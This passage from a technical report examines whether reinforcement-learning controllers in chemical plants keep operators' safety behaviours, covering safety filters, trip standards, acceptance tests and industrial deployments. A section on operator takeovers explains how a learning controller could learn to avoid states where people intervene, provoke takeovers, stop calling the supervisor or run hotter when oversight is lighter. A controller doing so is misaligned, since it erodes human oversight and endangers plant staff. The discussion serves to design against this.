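| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the controller flew well with the filter but could hardly fly without it. With a penalty weight of 10, the average score was the same with or without the filter, though scores without it varied widely. Every controller broke the limits when the team removed the filter, but larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

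Adding a filter only after training caused different problems. The score fell from 222.1 to 200.2, and a measure of how abruptly the drone changed its thrust was 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the controller trained with the filter and a weight of 10. This was partly due to *chattering*, in which the controller keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps pushing back. On the reactor, a filter added after training could preserve the margin but destroy the habit of small moves. Penalising the controller for breaking the limits, with no filter, also reduced the drone's measure, to 3.2.

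Even with this filter, 0.22% of training steps broke the limits, compared with 82.8% without a filter or penalty. The team had softened the limits so that the filter could always find an answer. For tests on a real drone, they treated the largest model errors as outliers and assumed an error of 0.0515, although they had measured errors as large as 0.1267. A plant's worst model errors may well come during upsets, so engineers should be cautious about discarding them.

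A policy doesn't always come to depend on its safety filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that the filter corrected a drifting car's controller heavily at first and less as training went on. Engineers can check whether their own policy is becoming dependent by logging each proposed action beside the executed one. If the corrections grow while the plant's readings stay the same, the filter is preserving a behaviour that the policy has lost.

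### Correcting a cloned policy in a polymerisation reactor

The closest filter test in process control uses the simulated polymerisation reactor described earlier, with data from PI controllers. Durkin and colleagues trained a network to predict a cost ĉ(s, a) from the state and action. At each step they nudged the policy's action downhill on this cost:

a ← a − η∇ĉ(s, a)

Here η is the step size and ∇ĉ is the slope of the cost with respect to the action. The network's design makes the cost *convex* in the action, so the correction cannot get stuck at a low point that is not the lowest.

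A standard network's predictions explained 99% of the variation in the cost, compared with 73% for the convex network's, but the convex network gave steadier corrections. The two networks' slopes for the coolant temperature often had opposite signs, so accurate predictions don't guarantee a useful correction.

The tests covered a start-up and two changes of product grade. The table gives average scores, where 0 is the worst logged run and 100 is the best.

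| Controller | Start-up | Grade down | Grade up | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged PI runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Clone | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Clone with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction helped the clone most in the grade-up test, where the clone had reacted too slowly. It barely changed the average for implicit Q-learning, but the worst start-up improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

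These results are good for control quality, but they don't show that the correction preserves safety behaviours. The objective is to minimise the sum of the errors in temperature and polymer concentration, so being 5 K too hot is penalised as much as being 5 K too cold, although only overheating can cause a runaway. The correction also replaced the clone's slow, smooth moves with faster ones that overshot at first. Durkin and colleagues report that the corrected clone stayed within safe bounds throughout the grade-up test, but that test lowers the temperature, so a runaway was less likely than in the other two tests. Including safety margin and move size in the objective might preserve more of what the clone had learned.

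### A conventional controller as a fallback

A plant can keep its old controller ready to take over. This preserves whatever the old controller already did, as long as the switch happens while it can still bring the process back under control. A PID loop tuned to hold the hypothetical reactor at 188 °C may be no use at 199 °C with the temperature rising. The loop also has no responses to rare events, so engineers would need to pair it with the feed-cut interlock.

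Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, run a conventional controller and a learned policy together on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. The policy first clones the conventional controller and then trains further. They add the policy's output to the conventional controller's only when a statistical model detects an abnormal state.

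When the two controllers' outputs are simply added, the conventional controller can't block the learned part's actions, although Abbas and colleagues describe it as a safety net. If the conventional controller opens the reactor's coolant valve by 2% and the learned part subtracts 3%, the valve closes by 1%. Clamping the learned part's contribution to ±1% would leave the valve opening by at least 1%. The design also leaves normal running to the conventional controller, which protects margins there, but the learned part has its influence during upsets, when the operators' rare responses matter most.

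### The trip and how often the plant needs it

Training can affect the safety instrumented system less than any other device outside the learner. Most process plants design this system to IEC 61511, an international standard that covers such systems from hazard study to decommissioning. The standard treats normal control as a separate layer, called the basic process control system. A learned controller would usually belong to that layer, along with its clamps, filters and fallback.

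IEC 61511 limits how much credit this layer can have. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains that engineers may credit a control system not built to the standard with reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. If that system also caused the problem, they may count only one protective layer within it. Suppose a clamp, a filter and a fallback each fail one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one failure in 1,000, but if the controller caused the upset, engineers may count only one of the three, which gives one failure in ten. This limit is sensible because all three may read the same thermometer or run on the same computer. The consultancy Kenexis adds that a standby copy of the control system doesn't count as redundancy for this purpose.

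A trip's reliability is only half of the calculation. Suppose another vessel has a cooling fault once every two years, and its operators keep enough margin for nine faults in ten to pass without reaching the trip. The trip then faces 0.05 demands a year. If it fails on one demand in 100, the accident rate is

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year

or one in 2,000 years. If a learner uses up the margin, every fault reaches the trip and the rate becomes

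0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year

or one in 200 years. Nobody has touched the trip, but the plant is ten times less safe. Restoring the original figure would take a trip that fails only once in 1,000 demands. The same thing would happen if the operators had been stopping nine faults in ten by cutting the feed early, and training erased that response.

Multiplying the demand rate by the fraction of time a trip is out of action overstates the risk when demands are frequent. A trip that is tested every year and develops a hidden fault once in 50 years is out of action about 1% of the time. Each hidden fault can cause only one accident before someone finds it, so accidents can't average more than about one in 50 years, however often the plant needs the trip.

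An increase in demands is hard to spot early. The chance of at least one demand in the first two years is 10% at the old rate and 63% at the new rate, so a single demand suggests an increase but doesn't prove it. Derbyshire notes that the second edition puts more emphasis on collecting field data, including data on demands. Plants could start counting demands before they install a learned controller, to get a baseline.

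The controller can also come to depend on the trip. If the simulator simply restarts after each trip, cutting the feed loses $600 of production while tripping loses nothing. Training may then produce a controller that lets the plant trip instead of cutting the feed, so the simulated reward has to include the real cost of a shutdown.

The second edition also requires plants to set a maximum time for bypassing the safety system and to provide other protection during the bypass. For the reactor, this protection could include lowering the setpoint clamp until the trip is back in service.

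### What the standards say about machine learning

The edition of IEC 61511 now on sale dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026). Derbyshire explains that it covers safety software written in restricted languages, while software written in general-purpose languages falls under the broader standard IEC 61508. A neural network inside the trip would therefore normally fall under IEC 61508. The software part of that standard's 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults, except in the least demanding safety functions.

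IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. The draft of its first part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), sorts AI software into three classes. Existing safety methods can handle class I, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate set of methods yet. The draft covers class I software, but it covers class II software only with the extra requirements of a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it covers the hardware but not the software. A deep network trained by reinforcement learning would probably fall into class II or III.

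These rules were not yet final when the latest notices appeared. ISO/IEC closed comments on one part of TS 22440 in April 2026, and in May IEC registered the final draft of the second part of IEC 61508, on hardware, for approval. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition.

For now, the simplest arrangement is a safety trip that uses no learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists the use of conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment as one of its three main subjects, though it is a technical report and sets no requirements. The British standards body BSI describes the same arrangement in the scope of TS 22440.

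The UK regulator HSE treats a control system as safety-related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard and, with other measures, makes that risk tolerable. Even if the trip doesn't use the network, the learned controller may meet this definition if a site needs it to cut the feed early to make the risk tolerable. The site could avoid this by putting the feed cut in a separate interlock.

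### When an operator takes over

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how interruptions affect learning. In one example, a robot can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it inside, so working outside earns less reward and the robot may learn to stay indoors. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it still learns the policy that would be best with no further interruptions.

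Ordinary SARSA fails this test because its updates include the operator's actions. Suppose the reactor is at 194 °C, where carrying on has a value of 100 and the operator's usual action, cutting the feed, has a value of 60. If operators take over half the time, SARSA gives this state an average value of 80, and the controller learns to avoid it. Q-learning would still use 100, whoever acts next. Orseau and Armstrong correct SARSA by drawing the next action in the update from the controller's own policy, even when the operator did something else. If the policy would have carried on, the value is 100 again.

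The proofs assume a finite problem and continued exploration. If operators take over every time the reactor reaches 194 °C, the controller collects no data on what would happen if it stayed in control, so the value of 100 is only a guess.

Off-policy methods such as Q-learning should also use the executed action in their updates. If the controller proposes holding the feed but the operator cuts it, and the log pairs the proposal with the result of the cut, the program learns that holding the feed lowers the temperature. Engineers should therefore record the proposed action, the executed action, who chose it, when the takeover began and ended, and the operator's reason.

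PPO needs different treatment because the operator's actions didn't come from its policy. The program can leave out the rows from the takeover and estimate the value of the state where the takeover began. It shouldn't treat the takeover as the end of a run with no further reward, because that would heavily penalise the controller for being interrupted when the reward is profit. If the reward is always negative, such as the negative of energy used, ending early would raise the total reward, and the controller could learn to provoke takeovers.

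Operators usually step in for a good reason, but if SARSA learned from takeovers, the controller would learn where people intervene, which isn't always where the danger is. If the night shift intervenes less and the controller receives the time of day, it could learn to run hotter at night. An explicit penalty for takeovers has the same weakness, and it could also teach the controller not to call the supervisor, because calls often lead to takeovers. Engineers could instead review each takeover, add any hazard it reveals to the reward or the limits, and store the operator's response for replay.

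The control system can enforce operator overrides without any learning. When an operator switches the coolant valve to manual, the control system can ignore the controller's commands to that valve and block increases in feed for ten minutes. It should still allow feed cuts, in case an upset begins during that time.

### Operators who seldom act

Override is useful only if the person taking over can still run the plant. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched an automatic system may have lost the skill to run it by hand. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct.

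On the invented reactor, five operators handled 40 upsets a year, or eight each. If a controller handles nine in ten, the operators are left with four a year between them, probably the hardest ones. If their success rate falls from 90% to 70%, they fail to handle 30% of those upsets instead of 10%, which triples the demands those upsets put on the trip.

Recent evidence comes mainly from other professions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly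 well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and diagnosing instrument failures. If plant operators are similar, they may still move a valve smoothly but take longer to work out which valve to move.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control on every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. Manual periods on the reactor would cost some profit, because operators need a wider handling margin than the controller. They would also give engineers fresh records of how operators run the plant. Simulator sessions can cover the pump failure, which nobody should practise on the real reactor, but they can't prepare operators for faults nobody has thought to simulate.

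## Testing what survived and handing over control in stages

Clamps, interlocks and attentive operators can keep a plant safe even after its controller has lost the safety behaviours it learned from the logs. An acceptance test must therefore check the actions the controller proposes as well as those that reach the valves. Engineers should also test the clone before reinforcement learning begins, to find out which stage of training caused any loss of these behaviours.

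### An acceptance test for the reactor

The easiest part of the test is replaying the log. A program gives the controller each recorded state and compares its action with the operators'. This works well for prohibitions, because the log contains 2,400 chances to raise the feed above 194 °C and the controller should take none of them. But replay can't show much about margin, because each new row resets the reactor to the state the operators had it in, and a controller that would run at 196 °C never gets there.

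In a simulation, the controller's own actions determine what happens next. Some runs start from 1,000 variations on the 40 logged upsets. Others include events missing from the log, such as a failed pump, a stuck valve, a thermometer that reads 3 °C low or a batch of unusually reactive feed. Most of these events come from the hazard study. Some runs should combine several faults, as happened at Toledo.

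Engineers also simulate whole years of operation and count the alarms, demands on the trip and takeovers. They need to look at the worst years as well as the average. Bloor and colleagues note that limiting violations only on average is usually not enough for engineering systems.

The table gives pass marks for the invented reactor.

| Safety behaviour | Test | Operators' figure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
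| Never raising the feed above 194 °C | Proposals before any clamp | 0 of 2,400 chances | 0 of 2,400 |
| Hazard margin | A simulated month of normal running | 8 °C for a pump failure | At least 8 °C after subtracting the controller's own handling margin |
| Small coolant moves, then waiting | The same month | At most 2% in five minutes | At most 2% in any five minutes |
| Opening the coolant valve in an upset | 1,000 simulated upsets | None (set from a plant test) | Fully open within one minute |
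| Cutting the feed early | The same upsets | 36 of 40 | 945 of 1,000 |
| Checking one thermometer against another | 1,000 simulated disagreements | 19 of 20 | 996 of 1,000 |
| Calling the supervisor | 1,000 simulated cases | 27 of 30 | 959 of 1,000, with enough time left to act |
| Leaving a valve alone once a colleague has taken it | 1,000 simulated takeovers | 0 of 60 opposed | 0 of 1,000 opposed |

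The mark of 945 looks strict, since the operators cut the feed in 90% of upsets and the tolerance is five percentage points. But 36 out of 40 is only an estimate of what operators do, with a standard error of 4.7 points, and no amount of simulation can make it more precise. To keep the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above −5 points, the controller has to cut the feed in about 94.5% of the test upsets. If the log held 400 upsets with the same 90% rate, 886 out of 1,000 would be enough. (These marks use the normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest samples.)

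Engineers should also fail the pump at 1,000 random moments. A controller that holds 190 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C is above 192 °C 2.3% of the time, so about 23 of these failures would reach the trip. A much higher number would suggest the controller responds too slowly or the temperature varies more than was measured in the normal month.

If a controller fails a test, engineers will retrain it and test it again. After enough rounds, it may do well only because they have tuned it to the test cases, so they should keep a separate set of cases for testing the final version.

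### Estimating results from the log alone

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy produced. This appeals to plant owners because the new controller doesn't have to run anything. The basic method gives each logged outcome the weight

w = π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

where π is the new policy and π_b is the operators' behaviour. Outcomes that followed actions the new policy favours count for more.

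Suppose training has left the reactor's controller cutting the feed in only 55% of upsets. The 36 upsets in which operators cut it get a weight of 0.55/0.9, or 0.61. The four in which they didn't get 0.45/0.1, or 4.5. The reactor tripped in two of the 36 and three of the four, so the estimated share of upsets that end in a trip is

(2 × 0.61 + 3 × 4.5) / 40 = 37%

compared with 12.5% for the operators. That is a useful warning, but most of it comes from four upsets. The 95% interval for "three out of four" runs from 19% to 99%, and that alone puts the estimate anywhere from 12% to 48%. The calculation also assumes that the operators' choices depended only on what the log recorded. If they left the feed alone mainly when an upset was already past saving, the estimate blames that choice for trips that nothing could have prevented.

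Longer sequences are much harder to evaluate because the weights multiply. If a controller's setpoints average 191 °C and the operators' average 188 °C, both with a standard deviation of 3 °C, each setpoint in a sequence divides the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative, by about 2.7. Over ten setpoints the factor is about 22,000, but a year's log contains only 87 sequences of that length. Methods that weight how often each state occurs avoid multiplying so many weights, but they still need the operators to have visited those states.

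The logs contain no outcomes to weight for actions operators never took, such as raising the feed above 194 °C. If the new controller takes one of these actions, the basic estimate leaves out the result, so any damage it would cause counts as zero.

Fitted Q evaluation instead trains a critic on the log to predict the total reward under the new policy. Its values for actions the operators never took are guesses. *Doubly robust* methods combine weights with a critic and can tolerate errors in one if the other is accurate, but neither is reliable in states that don't appear in the log. Engineers can report what share of the controller's actions have close neighbours in the log. If the share is 99% in normal running and 5% in upsets, the evaluation provides very little evidence about how the controller performs in upsets.

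### What a simulator built from the same log can't show

A simulator fitted to the operators' log has the same gaps as the clone. Suppose the reaction's heat release doubles every 10 °C. A straight line fitted between 182 and 194 °C is within 7% of the true value throughout that range, an error that noise could easily hide. A pump failure at 196 °C would take the reactor to 204 °C, where the same line underestimates the heat release by 28%, so the simulated reactor would look easier to save than the real one.

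Engineers often vary a simulator's parameters at random to make training more robust. This doesn't correct a model that has the wrong form, such as one that uses a straight line where the real relationship is curved, so a policy can pass thousands of randomised simulations that all have the wrong form. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's form from uncertainty about the parameters of a known model.

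A simulator built from the log can also get cause and effect wrong. Operators open the coolant valve when the reactor is heating up, so a carelessly fitted model may learn that opening the valve raises the temperature. Engineers can correct this by making small, deliberate valve moves on the plant when the temperature is steady. Other problems with the log are harder to fix. If a thermometer read 3 °C high during recording, the simulator reproduces the error. If operators shut down because of an odd noise from the pump, the simulator lacks that cue.

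The German chemical company Evonik acknowledges that historical data cover only a fraction of a plant's possible states. For its COMPAS project, its Oxeno business built simulations from physical models and measurements of the materials' properties, then checked them against operating data. It ran more than a million scenarios and trained fast AI models to reproduce the results. Extrapolating from physics is more trustworthy than extrapolating from a fitted curve, but operating data can confirm a simulation only in states where the plant has run. Data from accidents and equipment failures at similar plants would be a more independent check.

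### The ENEOS distillation column

ENEOS Materials handed over control in stages at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Control Global reports that operators were still adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, a task that PID and advanced process control had not fully solved.

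The team first trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a dynamic simulator built from plant data. Engineers then checked its actions, safety and likely energy savings against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they found its behaviour hard to explain or the savings unclear, they returned to training.

For the next six months the controller only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. After that, the controller moved the valves itself within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional operation.

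From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran for 35 days (840 hours) with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. In the year after the test, it kept the process stable even though temperatures varied by about 40 °C between seasons and the feed's composition varied from day to day. It also used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has been in service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and ENEOS reports no problems related to the model.

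This is a strong record for routine control, but the evidence comes from interested parties. Yokogawa, the automation supplier that developed the system with ENEOS, sponsored Control Global's 2026 account, and the figures come from an ENEOS manager's talk at Yokogawa's conference. The claim that the test was the first of its kind is based on Yokogawa's own February 2022 survey, according to a note in the company's announcement of the test.

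The case can't show whether operators' habits survive reinforcement learning, because the controller never copied the operators. Operators judged its behaviour after training. This kind of review may be a good way to protect safety behaviours nobody has listed, since each rejected recommendation shows where the controller and an operator differ, and the operator can explain why. Control Global doesn't report how many recommendations operators rejected, or how close the column ran to its limits before and after the change.

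Having the controller only advise operators has weaknesses as a test. Rejected recommendations are never carried out, so nobody sees their results, and operators who have accepted thousands of good recommendations may stop checking carefully. Six months of advice on the invented reactor would also cover only about 20 upsets. Even if the controller recommended cutting the feed in all 20, the true rate at which it does so could be as low as 86% (the 95% lower confidence bound).

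The reactor's owners could begin closed-loop control with the setpoint clamped at 188 °C, then raise the clamp to 189 °C and finally to 190 °C. Google similarly began its automatic cooling control with a narrow range. Each increase should depend on the evidence for each behaviour, not on a fixed number of weeks.

### What zero events can prove

If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in time t is

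e^(−λt)

If no events occur in time t, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is λ = ln 20 / t, or about 3/t, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 5%.

The 840-hour test was too short to rule out a rate as high as about 31 takeovers a year, or one every 12 days. Four years without a model-related problem still don't rule out a rate as high as 0.75 such problems a year, or one every 16 months. The true rates may well be much lower, but these records alone can't establish that.

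Both bounds assume a constant event rate, but a test in January and February is weak evidence about the summer. They also assume that somebody recognises and records every event, and people may disagree about whether a problem was "model-related". The four years include shutdowns, when there was nothing to control. If the column ran for 90% of the time, the second bound rises to 0.83 a year. If engineers had replaced the model after two years, the current version would have only two years of evidence, and its bound would be 1.5 a year. Successful trials are also more likely to be published, so a trial chosen because it went well is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance.

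Field time is good evidence about behaviours that plants need often. On the invented reactor, four years would provide about 160 upsets. But demonstrating an accident rate of one in 2,000 years would take about 6,000 accident-free years. A hundred reactors could accumulate those years in 60, if they all had the same controller and the same hazards throughout.

Field time also tests a controller only in the conditions that occur. A pump that fails once in 30 years on average has about an 88% chance of running for four years without failing. A four-year field trial would therefore probably not reveal that a controller had no useful response to a pump failure.

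Engineers learn more by estimating the parts of the accident rate separately. They can take the pump's failure rate from records of many similar pumps, test the controller's response in simulation, and test the trip directly. None of these estimates takes thousands of years, though each has its own weaknesses.

### Industrial controllers in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa now sells this kind of control as part of a standard product. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), version R7.02 of its CENTUM plant control system supports "AI control" and went on sale on 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the AI block runs inside the field controller, the computer that runs the ordinary control loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual screens. (AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles,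 and nobody reads them before publication, so its details need some caution.)

This should make learned controllers much easier to install, since Le Fil IA reports that Yokogawa has deployed over 30,000 CENTUM systems. But a block in the same field controller as the PID loops shares their hardware, so a site couldn't treat those loops as independent protection if the block failed. Each site would also need its own simulator and acceptance test.

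In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement learning agents were controlling a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) explains that the companies trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

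The announcement also lists a significant fall in manual intervention as a benefit. This probably reduces operators' workload, but it's hard to interpret as evidence of safety. Operators may intervene less because the process is steadier or because they are watching less closely. The number of interventions per upset would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI partly by its ability to handle some situations it hasn't met before. A buyer could turn that into an acceptance test by asking which unfamiliar situations the supplier tried and what happened in each. If several agents control one unit, the test should run them together, because two actions that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

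Evonik's COMPAS only advises operators at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. Evonik says such plants often run with a safety margin to protect product quality, and the models help find the best balance between quality and energy. A margin kept for quality may also protect against a hazard, so operators should check whether it does before reducing it.

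The table compares these systems with the algae reactor in Almería.

| System | Training | Who changes the settings | Reported learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Reinforcement learning on a simulator | Controller | None |
| Fadhili gas plant | Reinforcement learning on a simulator | Controller | None |
| CENTUM R7.02 | Reinforcement learning on a simulator | Controller | None |
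| Evonik COMPAS | Models trained on simulated scenarios | Operators | None |
| Algae reactor | Reinforcement learning on data from a conventional loop | Controller | Retrained every night |

The four commercial systems therefore provide no evidence about what happens to a safety behaviour while a controller keeps learning on the plant. If their models stay fixed, the models can't lose a learned behaviour in service, but they can become less suitable as the plant changes.

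### Retraining as a change to the plant

Equipment ages and feed suppliers change, so most controllers will eventually need an update. Bloor and colleagues describe work by Petsagkourakis and co-workers, who trained a policy for bioprocesses on an approximate model, then adapted it to the true process with further online training. Zhang and Li instead use a learning agent to update the parameters of a predictive controller's model, for example as a catalyst loses activity. Their approach is easier to review because an engineer can judge whether 80% catalyst activity is plausible, but can't read a safety margin from a network's weights.

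Before changing their technology, equipment or procedures, plants covered by the US process safety rule must consider the change's technical basis and its effect on safety, and have it authorised. The rule exempts only replacements in kind, such as swapping a valve for an identical one. A retrained network can respond differently to the same readings, so it would be hard to classify as a replacement in kind.

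Engineers should keep each controller version's weights, training data, reward, limits, simulator version and test results, and record why it was changed and who approved it. Taum Sauk had no such record for its raised backup probes.

Engineers should run the full acceptance test after every retraining, because retraining can erase rare responses. They should compare the results with the operators' original figures rather than the previous version's. If the test allowed each version to cut the feed five percentage points less often than the one before, the rate could fall from 90% to 40% over ten versions without any of them failing.

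A controller that retrains every night changes 365 times a year, too often for a committee to review each change. Owners could instead approve the retraining procedure, with fixed limits on what it may change. Each new version would then have to pass an automatic test before it could replace the previous one. People would still review any change to the reward, the sensors or the limits.

Government guidance supports this kind of oversight but doesn't set pass marks. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The guidance recommends that owners understand AI's risks, consider whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and maintain human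 oversight and ways to fail safely.

In the European Union, a controller's legal status may depend on what the site relies on it to do. Le Fil IA reports that one annex of the AI law classes safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply as high-risk, but doesn't list chemicals or refining. Under a change adopted in July 2026, a system used only for optimisation, automation or quality control doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The high-risk category might therefore cover a controller that a gas supplier relies on to prevent an accident, but not one used only to save steam.

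### Watching for drift and going back

Drift in a frequent behaviour is fairly easy to detect. Suppose the reactor's daily mean temperature is normally 190 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C between days. If the days were independent, an alert at 190.6 °C would give a false alarm about once every two years. It would detect a 1 °C rise on the first day 98% of the time. Engineers can track the size of valve moves and of the safety filter's corrections in the same way.

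They also need to check whether the plant still matches the simulator. If a 2% coolant increase used to lower the temperature by 1 °C and now lowers it by 0.7 °C, the heat exchanger may be getting dirty. They then need to update the simulator and repeat the acceptance test, even though the controller hasn't changed.

Field monitoring is too slow for rare responses. Suppose retraining has reduced feed cuts from 90% of upsets to 60%, and engineers will investigate if the controller cuts the feed in six or fewer of its next ten upsets. Ten upsets take about three months to occur, and the engineers would still have a 38% chance of missing the drop. Testing the new version on simulated upsets before it goes live would find the problem much sooner.

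When monitoring reveals a fault, the plant can return to an earlier version of the controller or to conventional control. Restoring the old weights may not be enough. If engineers raised the reactor's setpoint clamp to 190 °C for a steadier controller, they have to lower it to 188 °C before operators take over, because people need a handling margin of 4 °C instead of 2 °C. If the controller learns off-policy, engineers also need to restore an earlier copy of its stored experience. Otherwise it may relearn the fault in the next training run from data the faulty version collected.

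The replacement controller should start from the current valve positions, so that the switch doesn't move them suddenly. If an upset has already begun, the interlock or an operator should deal with it before anyone changes controllers. Engineers can rehearse the switch during the operators' scheduled periods of manual control, and check at the same time whether the old PID settings still suit the plant.
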